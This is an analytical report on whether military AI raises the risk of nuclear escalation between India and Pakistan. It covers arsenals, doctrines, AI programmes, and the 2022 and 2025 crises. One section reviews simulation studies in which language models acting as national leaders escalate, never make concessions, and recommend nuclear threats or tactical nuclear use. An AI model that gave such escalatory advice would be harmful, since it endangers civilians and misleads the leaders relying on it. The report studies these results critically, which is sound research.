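# Western analysts on military AI and the risk of nuclear escalation between India and Pakistan

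## What public documents show about the two arsenals and their use of AI

India and Pakistan have been declared nuclear powers since 1998, when each carried out a series of nuclear tests. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts six military crises between them since then, the latest being the conflict of 7 to 10 May 2025. Both countries' armed forces are also adopting artificial intelligence (AI), mostly as software that sorts sensor data, picks out targets or helps to steer drones. Analysts in the United States and Europe disagree about whether this makes nuclear war between the two more likely. Some expect AI to give leaders less time to verify a threat and choose a response, an effect called time compression, and to bring conventional fighting closer to nuclear forces. Others give far more weight to politics, geography and missiles.

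No public evidence shows AI controlling the launch of nuclear weapons in either country. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, argues that AI is adding to the danger but acknowledges that it is "not yet running nuclear launch systems" in the region. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), look at all nine nuclear-armed states. They consider it clear that AI now contributes to many systems of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state controls its nuclear weapons. These systems are secret, but they assume that AI is used mainly for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has no large part in launch authority, targeting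 or crisis advice. The dispute over India and Pakistan is therefore mostly about AI in conventional forces and how those forces might affect nuclear decisions.

### The two arsenals

Neither government publishes the size of its arsenal. Outside analysts estimate it by observing each country's forces and working out how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 India had about 190 warheads, slightly more than a year earlier, and Pakistan had about 170, unchanged from a year earlier.

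| Estimated warheads, January 2026 | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| For aircraft | 48 | 36 |
| For land-based missiles | 104 | 126 |
| For submarine-launched missiles | 12 | none |
| Other stored warheads | 26 | 8 |
| Total | 190 | 170 |

The two countries have similar totals but different policies. India has had a no-first-use policy since 2003, except that it reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. According to *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), India does not distinguish "tactical" weapons for the battlefield from "strategic" ones for distant targets, because it regards nuclear weapons as a means to deter nuclear threats, not to fight.

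Pakistan makes no such promise. It sees its conventional forces as weaker than India's and is deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons. Its policy of "full spectrum deterrence" relies on nuclear weapons to deter both conventional and nuclear threats, from the battlefield upwards. The best-known public account of its red lines dates from January 2002, when General Khalid Kidwai, then in charge of the nuclear programme, described them to visiting Italian scientists. He said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or pushed the country into political collapse.

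Writers disagree about how low that threshold is. Sood describes it as lower than India's and says the ambiguity makes it more uncertain. Yusuf and Zeb read Kidwai's list as reassuring because the circumstances on it are extreme. Their reading fits 2002 better than the present, because in 2013 Pakistan began to deploy the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometres. The missile is useful mainly against forces at or just across the border.

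India and Pakistan are so close that neither would have much warning of a missile attack, whatever software it buys. The Indian city of Amritsar is about 30 miles from Lahore, in Pakistan. Pakistan's Abdali missile has a range of 200 kilometres and India's Prithvi-II has a range of 250 to 350, so both can hit targets across the border after a short flight.

Many of these weapons, including the aircraft and several types of missile on both sides, are also dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A country cannot be sure which warhead is on such a missile as it approaches, and if it bombs the launchers, it may destroy part of its rival's nuclear force. Analysts use the term "entanglement" when nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, sensors or communications.

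Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its launchers, and analysts have long assumed that India does the same. Yusuf and Zeb call this "recessed deterrence", meaning that either side would have to take several steps before it could fire. As long as the warheads are stored separately, a software error in a radar or a drone cannot lead straight to a nuclear launch, because people would still have to bring warhead and missile together.

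India's practice may be changing. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release of 8 June, said that India "may now occasionally deploy" a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. That number is about 12, all on one nuclear-powered submarine that makes occasional patrols. Kristensen and Korda infer it, with "considerable uncertainty", from India's sea patrols and its move towards keeping missiles in sealed canisters. Twelve is also the full load of short-range missiles that the submarine INS Arihant can carry. The figure is best read as an estimate of what one submarine might take to sea, not a count of warheads that India keeps permanently ready.

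### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when a government knowingly chooses to go further, for example by answering an attack on one base with attacks on ten.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side crosses one of the other's thresholds without expecting to. For example, an Indian government that set out to weaken Pakistan's air force could not know in advance what share of it counts as "a large part" on Kidwai's list, and might find out only from Pakistan's response. Accidental escalation starts with a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a launcher malfunctioning or an officer firing without orders.

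The distinction matters for claims about AI because the remedies differ. Better testing and a second human check can reduce accidents, but they do little to reduce the risk from a threshold that the other side has chosen to keep vague, and nothing to stop a government that wants to escalate.

### Military AI in the two forces

India has been open about its plans for military AI. In 2019 it set up two bodies to bring AI into the armed services, the Defence AI Project Agency and a Defence AI Council that the defence minister heads. Khan writes that India's conventional forces already include automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted surveillance and counter-drone systems. She also mentions tests with loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target. She gives no numbers or performance figures. Her account supports the claim that India has these systems,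 but it doesn't show how much they rely on AI.

On 27 October 2026, the Indian AI company Sarvam announced an agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff, the defence ministry headquarters that coordinates the army, navy and air force. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists planned areas of focus that include decision support, target acquisition and merging data along the whole chain from sensor to weapon, with humans keeping oversight of operational decisions. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) describes the deal as a five-year umbrella agreement for separate projects. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists more administrative uses, including research, knowledge management and training.

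If the projects succeed, all three of India's services will have decision-support systems built on common models. Such systems organise information or recommend actions to a human who decides. That would be a real change, but so far only a framework has been signed. The framework extends to joint organisations under the Integrated Defence Staff. India's Strategic Forces Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal, also draws on all three services, but IANS mentioned no nuclear body or nuclear use. In mid-November the Integrated Defence Staff publicised a seminar in Pune on the theme "AI vs AI", where officers, academics and companies discussed AI-enabled weapons and autonomous systems. IANS's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026) describes talks and an industry display but does not mention a new system entering service.

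There is less public evidence for Pakistan, and much of it comes through Khan. The Pakistan Air Force has set up AI research centres, according to an August 2020 press report she cites. In February 2026 the air force completed "Golden Eagle", an exercise centred on AI-enabled, networked operations. It combined cyber, space and electronic warfare, and crewed aircraft operated with strike drones and loitering munitions. Khan adds that the army is investing in drones, cyber capabilities and AI for surveillance, mainly to offset India's growing technological lead.

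Golden Eagle is better evidence than a signed agreement because forces took part in it. It shows what the air force wants to be able to do, but not that the software would work under real jamming and deception or that squadrons use it routinely.

India has used Israeli-made Heron drones, and Pakistan has used Turkish Bayraktar TB2s and Chinese CH-4s. Khan writes that both countries are adding AI to drone navigation, targeting and swarm coordination, which is plausible. But a remotely piloted drone can cross a border without any AI on board, so the size of a drone fleet is a poor guide to how far a military has automated its decisions.

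### Saalman's survey of Indian documents

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), published by SIPRI in February, is a more systematic study. It examines official documents from the three countries, supplemented by technical, media and industry reports, and sorts the material into posture (national policy), norms (shared rules of conduct) and systems (weapons and their platforms). The study covers India but not Pakistan, so it cannot be used to compare the two rivals.

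India was the least forthcoming of the three. The main official text on its nuclear command and control is still a short press release from January 2003. Under the arrangement it describes, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, while an Executive Council chaired by the national security adviser provides advice and carries out orders. India has published almost nothing on AI in connection with nuclear weapons. In 2018 a defence ministry task force listed nuclear warfare among the fields for AI but gave no specifics. A July 2022 government report on AI in defence ranges from autonomous weapons to logistics but never uses the word "nuclear". Saalman also met what she calls a "concerted refusal" among Indian envoys to the United Nations to discuss AI and nuclear issues together. However, the interviews she cites took place in 2018, and today's officials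 may be more willing.

Because there is so little official material, Saalman's findings on Indian weapons depend heavily on trade and defence news, and some are better supported than others. The firmest comes from the director of a state missile laboratory, who in February 2025 described using AI to streamline production of the Agni, Prithvi and Akash missiles. Faster or more reliable production could affect the size of the arsenal, but it doesn't affect who decides to fire. Saalman also treats all three missiles as carriers of nuclear weapons, whereas Kristensen and Korda include only the Agni and Prithvi in their table of India's nuclear forces.

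It is also unclear whether the Rafale fighter has a nuclear role. Saalman counts it as nuclear-capable and reports that it has a French AI accelerator that processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Kristensen and Korda assign the nuclear role to two older aircraft, the Jaguar and the Mirage 2000H, though Sood expects the Rafale to replace the Jaguar. Saalman thinks the navy is building AI into the control systems of its next warships, including nuclear vessels. She notes that the Ghatak, a stealthy combat drone still in development, has no defined nuclear mission. She concludes that India's AI-related weapons are not strongly nuclear-related, but that some could acquire nuclear uses later.

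### The analysts and their institutions

SIPRI, in Stockholm, supplies much of the factual information used in this debate, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine on nuclear and other global dangers, supplies much of the rest. Their warhead estimates are not independent, because Kristensen and Korda publish their detailed estimates in the *Bulletin*'s "Nuclear Notebook" and summarise them for SIPRI. On AI, the *Bulletin* has published work on other countries, including a 2018 article by Saalman on China's nuclear posture.

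The South Asia program at the Stimson Center in Washington runs the online magazine *South Asian Voices*. Many of the magazine's writers come from India and Pakistan, and their articles do not represent Stimson's views. Khan was the program's deputy director until 2025. She now writes independently, and the Seoul-based Asia-Pacific Leadership Network published her commentary.

The same caution applies to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also in Washington, whose Nuclear Policy Program works to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Its two February 2026 papers on India and Pakistan are about nuclear signalling, the words and gestures by which governments try to influence a crisis, and not about AI. One is by Sood, a former Indian diplomat, and is mainly about India's conduct. The other is by Zeb and Yusuf, who was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and is mainly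 about Pakistan's. Yusuf and Zeb state that their views are their own. All three writers are from the region and know its crises at first hand.

RAND, a large American research organisation with long ties to the US military, has written on AI and nuclear war in general. Its best-known paper on the subject, by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn in 2018, is not a study of India and Pakistan. BASIC, the British American Security Information Council, is a small London think tank that works on reducing nuclear risk. Among the works named so far, only Khan's commentary is mainly about AI in relations between India and Pakistan, and it is a short argument with policy proposals rather than original research.

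## How AI could shorten a crisis or threaten nuclear forces, in theory and simulation

Analysts argue that conventional military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war through less time for decisions, fear of losing nuclear weapons to a first strike, or attacks on systems that nuclear and conventional forces share. None of these arguments requires AI to have a role in ordering a launch. Khan applies all of them to India and Pakistan. Two more general works explain them more fully. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) is a SIPRI paper, and *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) updates a Cold War theory by the political scientist Barry Posen.

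### Time compression and automation bias

Software that merges radar, drone and satellite data can propose targets faster than a human staff can. According to an April 2026 article in South Asian Voices, US forces using AI tools struck 2,000 targets in the first four days of their war with Iran. Striking that many would have taken about six months in earlier operations, such as the campaign against Islamic State. The wars differed in their aims and in the forces involved, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in speed came from software.

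Khan applies the argument to a hypothetical border clash. One side's air-defence system reports an incoming attack, and officers have only seconds to check it. They accept the system's output because they have learned to trust it, a tendency called automation bias. But the report may be wrong because the software misclassified a radar track, or because the enemy sent a false signal or a confusing swarm of drones. If the officers' side retaliates before anyone has verified the attack, the other side sees an unprovoked strike and responds. The clash may have grown into a larger war by the time political leaders have the facts.

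Chernavskikh and Palayer explain why human checks can fail. Operators often can't follow the reasoning behind a machine-learning system's output, and even when they understand the system, they may not have time to test its answer. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines its path, but it is much worse at inferring an enemy's intentions, which leaders often most need to know. There is some evidence that checks are hurried in real targeting. South Asian Voices cites reports that Israeli personnel took about 20 seconds to verify targets from an AI system called Lavender.

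The weak step in this chain is from a false alarm to retaliation. An air-defence crew that trusts a false track wastes a missile or shoots down the wrong aircraft. A strike across the border normally needs a decision higher up, and nuclear use needs several more. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that storing warheads apart from launchers adds further delay. The argument therefore explains how a skirmish could grow into a larger conventional war better than how that war would become nuclear.

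### A missile flight of five or six minutes

A rough calculation shows how little time AI would have to help or hurt in a crisis between India and Pakistan. India's BrahMos cruise missile flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or about 0.83 to 0.95 kilometres a second depending on altitude, so it covers 300 kilometres in between five and six minutes. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Singer (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying and answering a nuclear strike at roughly 15 to 30 minutes and warns that hypersonic weapons reduce it to less than ten. India and Pakistan are so close that their warning times are already that short.

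Suppose the defender detects the launch at once and has five and a half minutes, or 330 seconds. Neither country publishes how long each step takes, so the divisions below are assumptions.

| Assumed seconds | Without AI | With AI in detection and identification |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | 60 | 20 |
| Identification | 90 | 40 |
| Contact with leaders | 90 | 90 |
| Left for a decision | 90 | 180 |
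| Total | 330 | 330 |

In this case AI doubles the time leaders have. Johnson mostly stresses the dangers, but he also argues that AI in early-warning systems could reduce false alarms, and that it may be most useful to countries without the advanced satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. His example is China, but the reasoning also applies to India and Pakistan.

AI can also leave leaders less time to decide. They gain no time if commanders use the saved 90 seconds to fire back sooner, and they lose time if the software raises more false alarms, because someone has to dismiss each one. An attacker with faster targeting can launch a second salvo before the defender has assessed the first, even though the missiles fly no faster. Assuming instant detection is also optimistic, because a low-flying missile stays below the horizon of ground radar for most of its route and could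 leave the defender less than a minute of warning.

Faster identification has a limit too: it can't reveal which warhead a dual-capable missile carries.

However, neither government has to make a nuclear decision before the missile lands. That deadline matters most to states that plan to launch on warning, before an attack can destroy their weapons, and Chernavskikh and Palayer give Russia and the United States as examples. As long as India and Pakistan keep most warheads separate from their launchers, a five-minute missile flight puts more pressure on air defences and on leaders trying to reach safety than on the nuclear forces.

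### Fear of counterforce

Both countries rely heavily on mobile missiles, which survive by moving and hiding. AI can search satellite images, drone video and other data for signs of the missiles that human analysts would miss. A government that believes its rival can find its launchers may feel pressure to use them in a crisis before it loses them. Khan thinks this fear could begin with conventional targets such as air bases and command centres, because leaders who believe the enemy is watching their command system may expect an attack on it. Chernavskikh and Palayer also warn that the state with better surveillance may become more willing to strike.

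Johnson argues that a rival's belief in a counterforce capability matters more for inadvertent escalation than how effective the capability is. He describes Chinese analysts who overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. In a 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn took a similar view and added that a tracking system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. If India bought better surveillance to watch Chinese forces, for example, Pakistan would still have to consider what that surveillance could find in Pakistan.

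On the other hand, a disarming strike has to find and destroy almost every weapon. Suppose that Pakistan disperses 50 launchers and India has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five would survive. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that none survived would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200. Even with a 99 per cent chance per launcher, India would have only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all under the same assumption. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because one good decoy could mislead every search and one intelligence breakthrough could expose many launchers at once.

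Chernavskikh and Palayer also argue, without calculations, that even with AI an attacker would need large conventional or nuclear forces to destroy hardened and dispersed targets. They expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain able to survive an attack in the near term. They are less confident about smaller and less varied arsenals, naming those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. They don't estimate how much more vulnerable these forces might become, so their paper supports the concern but doesn't show that a disarming strike is now feasible.

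Storing warheads apart from launchers keeps frightened leaders from firing on impulse, but leaders who know they need time to prepare may start moving warheads to the launchers earlier. Better surveillance would make that movement easier to see, and the rival could then mistake a precaution for preparation to attack. In South Asia, fear of a counterforce strike seems more likely to cause early alerts and dispersal than an immediate launch.

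Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine is some evidence that conventional threats can affect nuclear policy. It put more emphasis on attacks from the air, explicitly including drones, as grounds for nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect this to Russian concern about drone attacks during the war in Ukraine. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case shows a change in declared policy but not a direct path to nuclear use.

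### Entanglement

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment made the best-known argument about entangled command systems in his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*. He was writing about the United States, Russia and China. Some of their satellites, radars and communications links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, an enemy has good reason to attack these systems because they help the other side fight. But the attack also weakens the victim's ability to detect a nuclear strike or send orders to its nuclear forces. The victim can't be sure the attacker's purpose was only conventional, and may respond as if a nuclear attack were coming.

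AI could make such attacks more likely or harder to interpret. Khan points out that it helps find software vulnerabilities faster and improves spoofing (creating false signals). If Indian or Pakistani leaders thought an intruder had cut their communications or tampered with their warning data, they might act quickly for fear that they would soon be unable to. She calls the result accidental escalation, though "inadvertent" would be more exact if the attacker broke in on purpose.

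Targeting errors could lead to the same misunderstanding. South Asian Voices warns that rocket, artillery and missile systems can have similar signatures, so software might label a dual-capable missile unit as ordinary artillery. An Indian officer said that an AI targeting system India used in the May 2025 conflict was 94 per cent accurate. If he meant correct identifications, about six in every hundred would be wrong. The risk of nuclear escalation depends on how often those errors would involve nuclear-capable units, which the figure does not measure.

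Acton's argument only partly applies to South Asia. Neither India nor Pakistan has an early-warning network comparable to the American one, and there is little public information about which of their radars and communications links serve nuclear forces. There is much better evidence that each country's nuclear and conventional forces share aircraft and missiles. That entanglement can cause the same problem without AI, as can a strike on an air base near nuclear headquarters, such as India's attack on Nur Khan in May 2025. AI might increase the number of such attacks or the mistakes in them.

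### Expert workshops and simulated crises

Researchers can't test these arguments in a real nuclear crisis, so they use expert discussion and simulation. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops, with 15 to 19 participants each, on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn report that participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could seriously weaken that stability, but disagreed about how or why. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could track an enemy's launchers. A second group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because the enemy could fool the software with deceptive data.

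In one scenario, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons and persuaded an invading Indian force to withdraw. The scenario was a starting point for discussion, not a forecast, and AI did not cause the nuclear use. The participants also considered benefits of AI, including better verification of arms-control treaties and advisory systems that might reduce human error. The workshops are a useful record of expert disagreement before modern language models existed, but they can't show how likely any of the outcomes is.

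Later researchers put language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the place of national leaders. In a widely cited 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play all eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. The study had no human participants for comparison, so Chernavskikh and Palayer misread it when they cite it as evidence that models chose more escalatory options than humans did.

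Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they instructed it to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. A test of one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it does show that a model's tendency to escalate can depend heavily on its settings and instructions.

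In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more capable models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as leaders of fictional nuclear superpowers. Each turn, each model chose a public signal and a private action without seeing its opponent's choice. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.

Press coverage of Payne's experiment often featured the figure of 95 per cent, which is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, not the share in which they fired nuclear weapons. Even so, each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random "accident" in the simulation made its chosen attack more extreme.

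GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was a known final turn, after which a losing side had no chance to recover. It did not give the model less time to think or to check a warning, so the result is not clear evidence for the argument about time compression. Payne also used different scenarios for the deadline games, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios.

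Fewer studies name India and Pakistan. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) includes a crisis involving France and Pakistan over a border dispute with India, but it measures how much a model's answers vary, not how likely war is. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in three regions, in which all three models tested chose some civilian targets. This finding is relevant to the quality of AI military advice, but the study doesn't measure nuclear escalation.

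Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between India and Pakistan in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, changed the name of the country the model was advising, and asked each question five times. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 11.2 per cent of answers for India and 19.9 per cent for Pakistan. The rate was higher for Pakistan in all eight models. The gap was small in ERNIE (6.0 against 8.9 per cent) and large in GLM (16.3 against 34.6 per cent), both Chinese models. Most of the nuclear recommendations were threats. Across all countries, each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

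The difference may partly reflect the two countries' different nuclear policies, so Jensen and colleagues don't call it a bias. Their scenarios leave out current alliances and rivalries, and each is a single multiple-choice question with no enemy response. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The results are a reason not to rely on one answer from one model. The study doesn't simulate an India–Pakistan crisis, and there is no public evidence that either government takes nuclear advice from such a system.

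### The sceptical case

Singer thinks simulations like Payne's draw attention to the wrong danger, because no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. He says that enemies can manipulate a system's inputs and that there is no data from nuclear wars to train it on. He also points to a US law and a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. His main argument is that political leaders don't give up decisions this important or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement.

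The political argument applies well to India and Pakistan. Leaders there have no obvious reason to give up that power, and Jensen and colleagues list both countries among the seven nuclear states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control. The technical problems are also the same there. The legal examples don't apply, because neither the American law nor the understanding with China binds either country.

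Singer adds that armed forces want AI mainly for fast-moving conventional combat, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. This holds for cities and air bases but is less convincing for Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile, which is meant for use against an advancing army. To hit moving forces, Pakistan would need recent information about their position, and armies already use AI to find such targets. A human could therefore fully control the launch but still depend on software to know where to aim.

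The same distinction limits Singer's point about leaders' confidence in their own judgement. Even a prime minister who would never ask AI whether to use nuclear weapons may well rely on a briefing that staff prepared with it. Chernavskikh and Palayer are mainly concerned with this earlier stage, when automation bias can affect what leaders believe is happening.

Singer argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to decide. Of these dangers, miscalculation applies most clearly to South Asia. India and Pakistan can count each other's aircraft and estimate each other's missiles, but neither has a comparable way to judge how well the other's software would work in a war. His worry about hypersonic weapons is less relevant there, because ordinary missiles already cross the border within minutes.

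## What the crises of 2022 and 2025 show

### The missile India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It landed near Mian Channu, in Punjab, where it damaged property but hurt no one. Pakistan formally protested but took no military action. India publicly admitted the launch days later and blamed a technical malfunction, but it later dismissed three air force officers.

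*Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* (2026), an essay in the Defence Horizon Journal, says Pakistani radar operators needed 60 to 90 seconds to identify the missile. That left commanders little time, because only two or three minutes passed between detection and impact, and they could not tell from radar whether it was an accident, a conventional strike or the start of a nuclear attack. These times are estimates, not times from radar records. The essay also says the missile travelled 250 to 300 kilometres inside Pakistan, but that is roughly the whole distance from the launch site at Sirsa to Mian Channu.

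AI had no known part in the accident or in Pakistan's response. The case matters to the argument about automated defences because it is the closest South Asia has come to the false alarm in Khan's hypothetical border clash, although here the missile was real. Perfect software would have correctly reported an Indian missile heading into Pakistan, but no sensor could have detected that the launch was unintended. An automatic system that shot the missile down would have done no harm, but one that went straight on to strike the launch site would have turned a blunder into an exchange of fire.

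Pakistan's restraint in 2022 came in peacetime, when an isolated missile made little sense as an attack. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) is a BASIC report that draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. McClafferty argues that the same accidental launch in May 2025 could have looked deliberate and brought immediate retaliation. That is plausible, though a stray missile might also have gone unnoticed among those India was firing on purpose.

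### Four days in May 2025

The May 2025 conflict followed a terrorist attack on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*, Clary (2025) pieced together what happened next from official briefings, press reports, satellite images and photographs of debris. He published it 18 days after the ceasefire and called it a rough draft.

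India waited fifteen days, then shortly after midnight on 7 May struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and two were in Pakistan's Punjab province, close to Indian-administered Kashmir. The other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper in Pakistan than any Indian strike since the war of 1971. India avoided military targets to show restraint, but this left Pakistan's air defences intact and may have led to the loss of Indian aircraft. Clary found evidence that Pakistan shot down as many as four. Pakistan claimed six at the time, and its military had raised the figure to eight by August 2026, according to Pakistan Link's *India's Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers* (2026).

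Over the next two nights, India said, Pakistan sent several hundred drones across the border. Many were cheap models that could clutter radar screens and reveal where the Indian defences were. India answered with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones aimed at air-defence radars, including one in Lahore. On the night of 9–10 May it escalated, striking at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, next to the capital. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases. Commercial satellite images confirm hits on most of the Pakistani air bases India named, but no comparable evidence shows serious damage in India.

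Fewer than 200 people died in the conflict. Many, perhaps most, died in shelling and gunfire along the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir.

The United States at first kept its distance, and Vice President JD Vance called the war "none of our business". But by 9 May he was phoning India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and to India's foreign minister. Clary credits Washington with a major role in the ceasefire, while India insists that the ceasefire was bilateral.

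| Pakistan time | Event, following Clary's chronology |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9 pm | Vance warns Modi of a high risk of dramatic escalation |
| Around 11:30 pm | India apparently intercepts a Pakistani missile near Sirsa |
| 10 May, after 1:10 am | India reports high-speed missile attacks on its air bases |
| About 1:45 am | Pakistan's military spokesman alleges an Indian missile launch |
| About 2:30 am | India strikes Nur Khan |
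| 7:30 am | Reuters reports that Pakistan has called a meeting of its nuclear command body |
| By 8 am | Rubio and Munir have spoken |
| 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says no such meeting is scheduled |
| 3 pm | Senior officers of the two armies agree a ceasefire by telephone |

This record is weakest for the early hours of 10 May, and later work has not settled what happened then. McClafferty's chronology says India's strikes on the air bases started at 1:10 am. She cites two sources for this, but one of them, Clary's paper, gives 1:10 am as the time when India said Pakistani missiles began to arrive. Who escalated first that night depends on which account is correct.

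Clary also could not establish what had alarmed Washington before the heaviest fighting began. He suggests that American intelligence may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles, or a change in the readiness of its nuclear stockpile. McClafferty cites a Wall Street Journal report that the alarm was about an Indian BrahMos launch. Such a launch can't fully explain the alarm if, as debris indicates, India had already used the BrahMos on 7 May.

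### Speed and the 30-second claim

For most of the crisis, leaders had time. India's government took two weeks to choose its targets, and Pakistan used that time to evacuate some of the likely sites. After 7 May the two sides exchanged roughly one round of strikes a night. Even after the attack on Nur Khan, twelve and a half hours passed before the ceasefire.

The final night is better evidence for time compression. Clary thinks neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was" to retaliate. At 1:45 am, Pakistan's spokesman said India had fired six missiles and all of them had landed in the Indian state of Punjab. There is no evidence that this happened. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs that an Indian one was coming. A misreading would be a real example of the error that worries analysts of AI, but no public evidence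 shows which explanation is right or that software was involved.

Haste may also have helped end the fighting. Munir seems to have accepted the idea of a ceasefire before his staff could have worked out what Pakistan's missiles had hit. At that point he could believe that Pakistan had answered India's strikes, and a fuller damage assessment might have made it harder for him to stop fighting.

The most quoted evidence on speed is Rana Sanaullah's claim that Pakistan's military had "only 30-45 seconds" to analyse whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan might carry a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister and a former interior minister, was speaking to a Pakistani news channel, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. Business Today's *When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan* (2025) identifies the interviewer as the journalist Hamid Mir, and The Week's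 *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) took the remark from a clip on social media. All three outlets are Indian and repeat this one politician's statement.

Sanaullah's figure matches the worst case for a BrahMos strike. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* gives the missile a flight time of two to five minutes from northern or central India. Detection and identification take 60 to 90 seconds of that, which leaves between half a minute and four minutes. But the essay treats his claim as a reported perception, because no military log supports it. He also had a political reason to present India's strike as reckless.

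No one had to decide on nuclear retaliation within those seconds, either. Pakistan had by then been under conventional missile attack for three days, and India is not known to have put a nuclear warhead on the BrahMos. When the missile landed, its warhead turned out to be conventional, and Pakistan's leaders went on to discuss a ceasefire. If the claim is accurate, a fast missile caused a frightening moment, and AI was not involved.

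The little public information about the speed of Indian decisions suggests they were slower than the armed forces wanted. In *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, a War on the Rocks article named after India's term for the operation, Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026) write that decisions "possibly lagged" because military networks didn't connect properly and staff had to merge data by hand. They describe AI-enabled data fusion as something India wants after the war.

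### Nur Khan and entanglement

The explosions at Nur Khan woke residents of Islamabad. The air base shares a military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. Threlkeld (2026), in *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate*, describes the base as adjacent to the division's headquarters, while Clary puts the offices more than a kilometre away. That is a wide margin for a precise missile aimed at an air base, but it offers little reassurance to people nearby who can't know where the next one will land.

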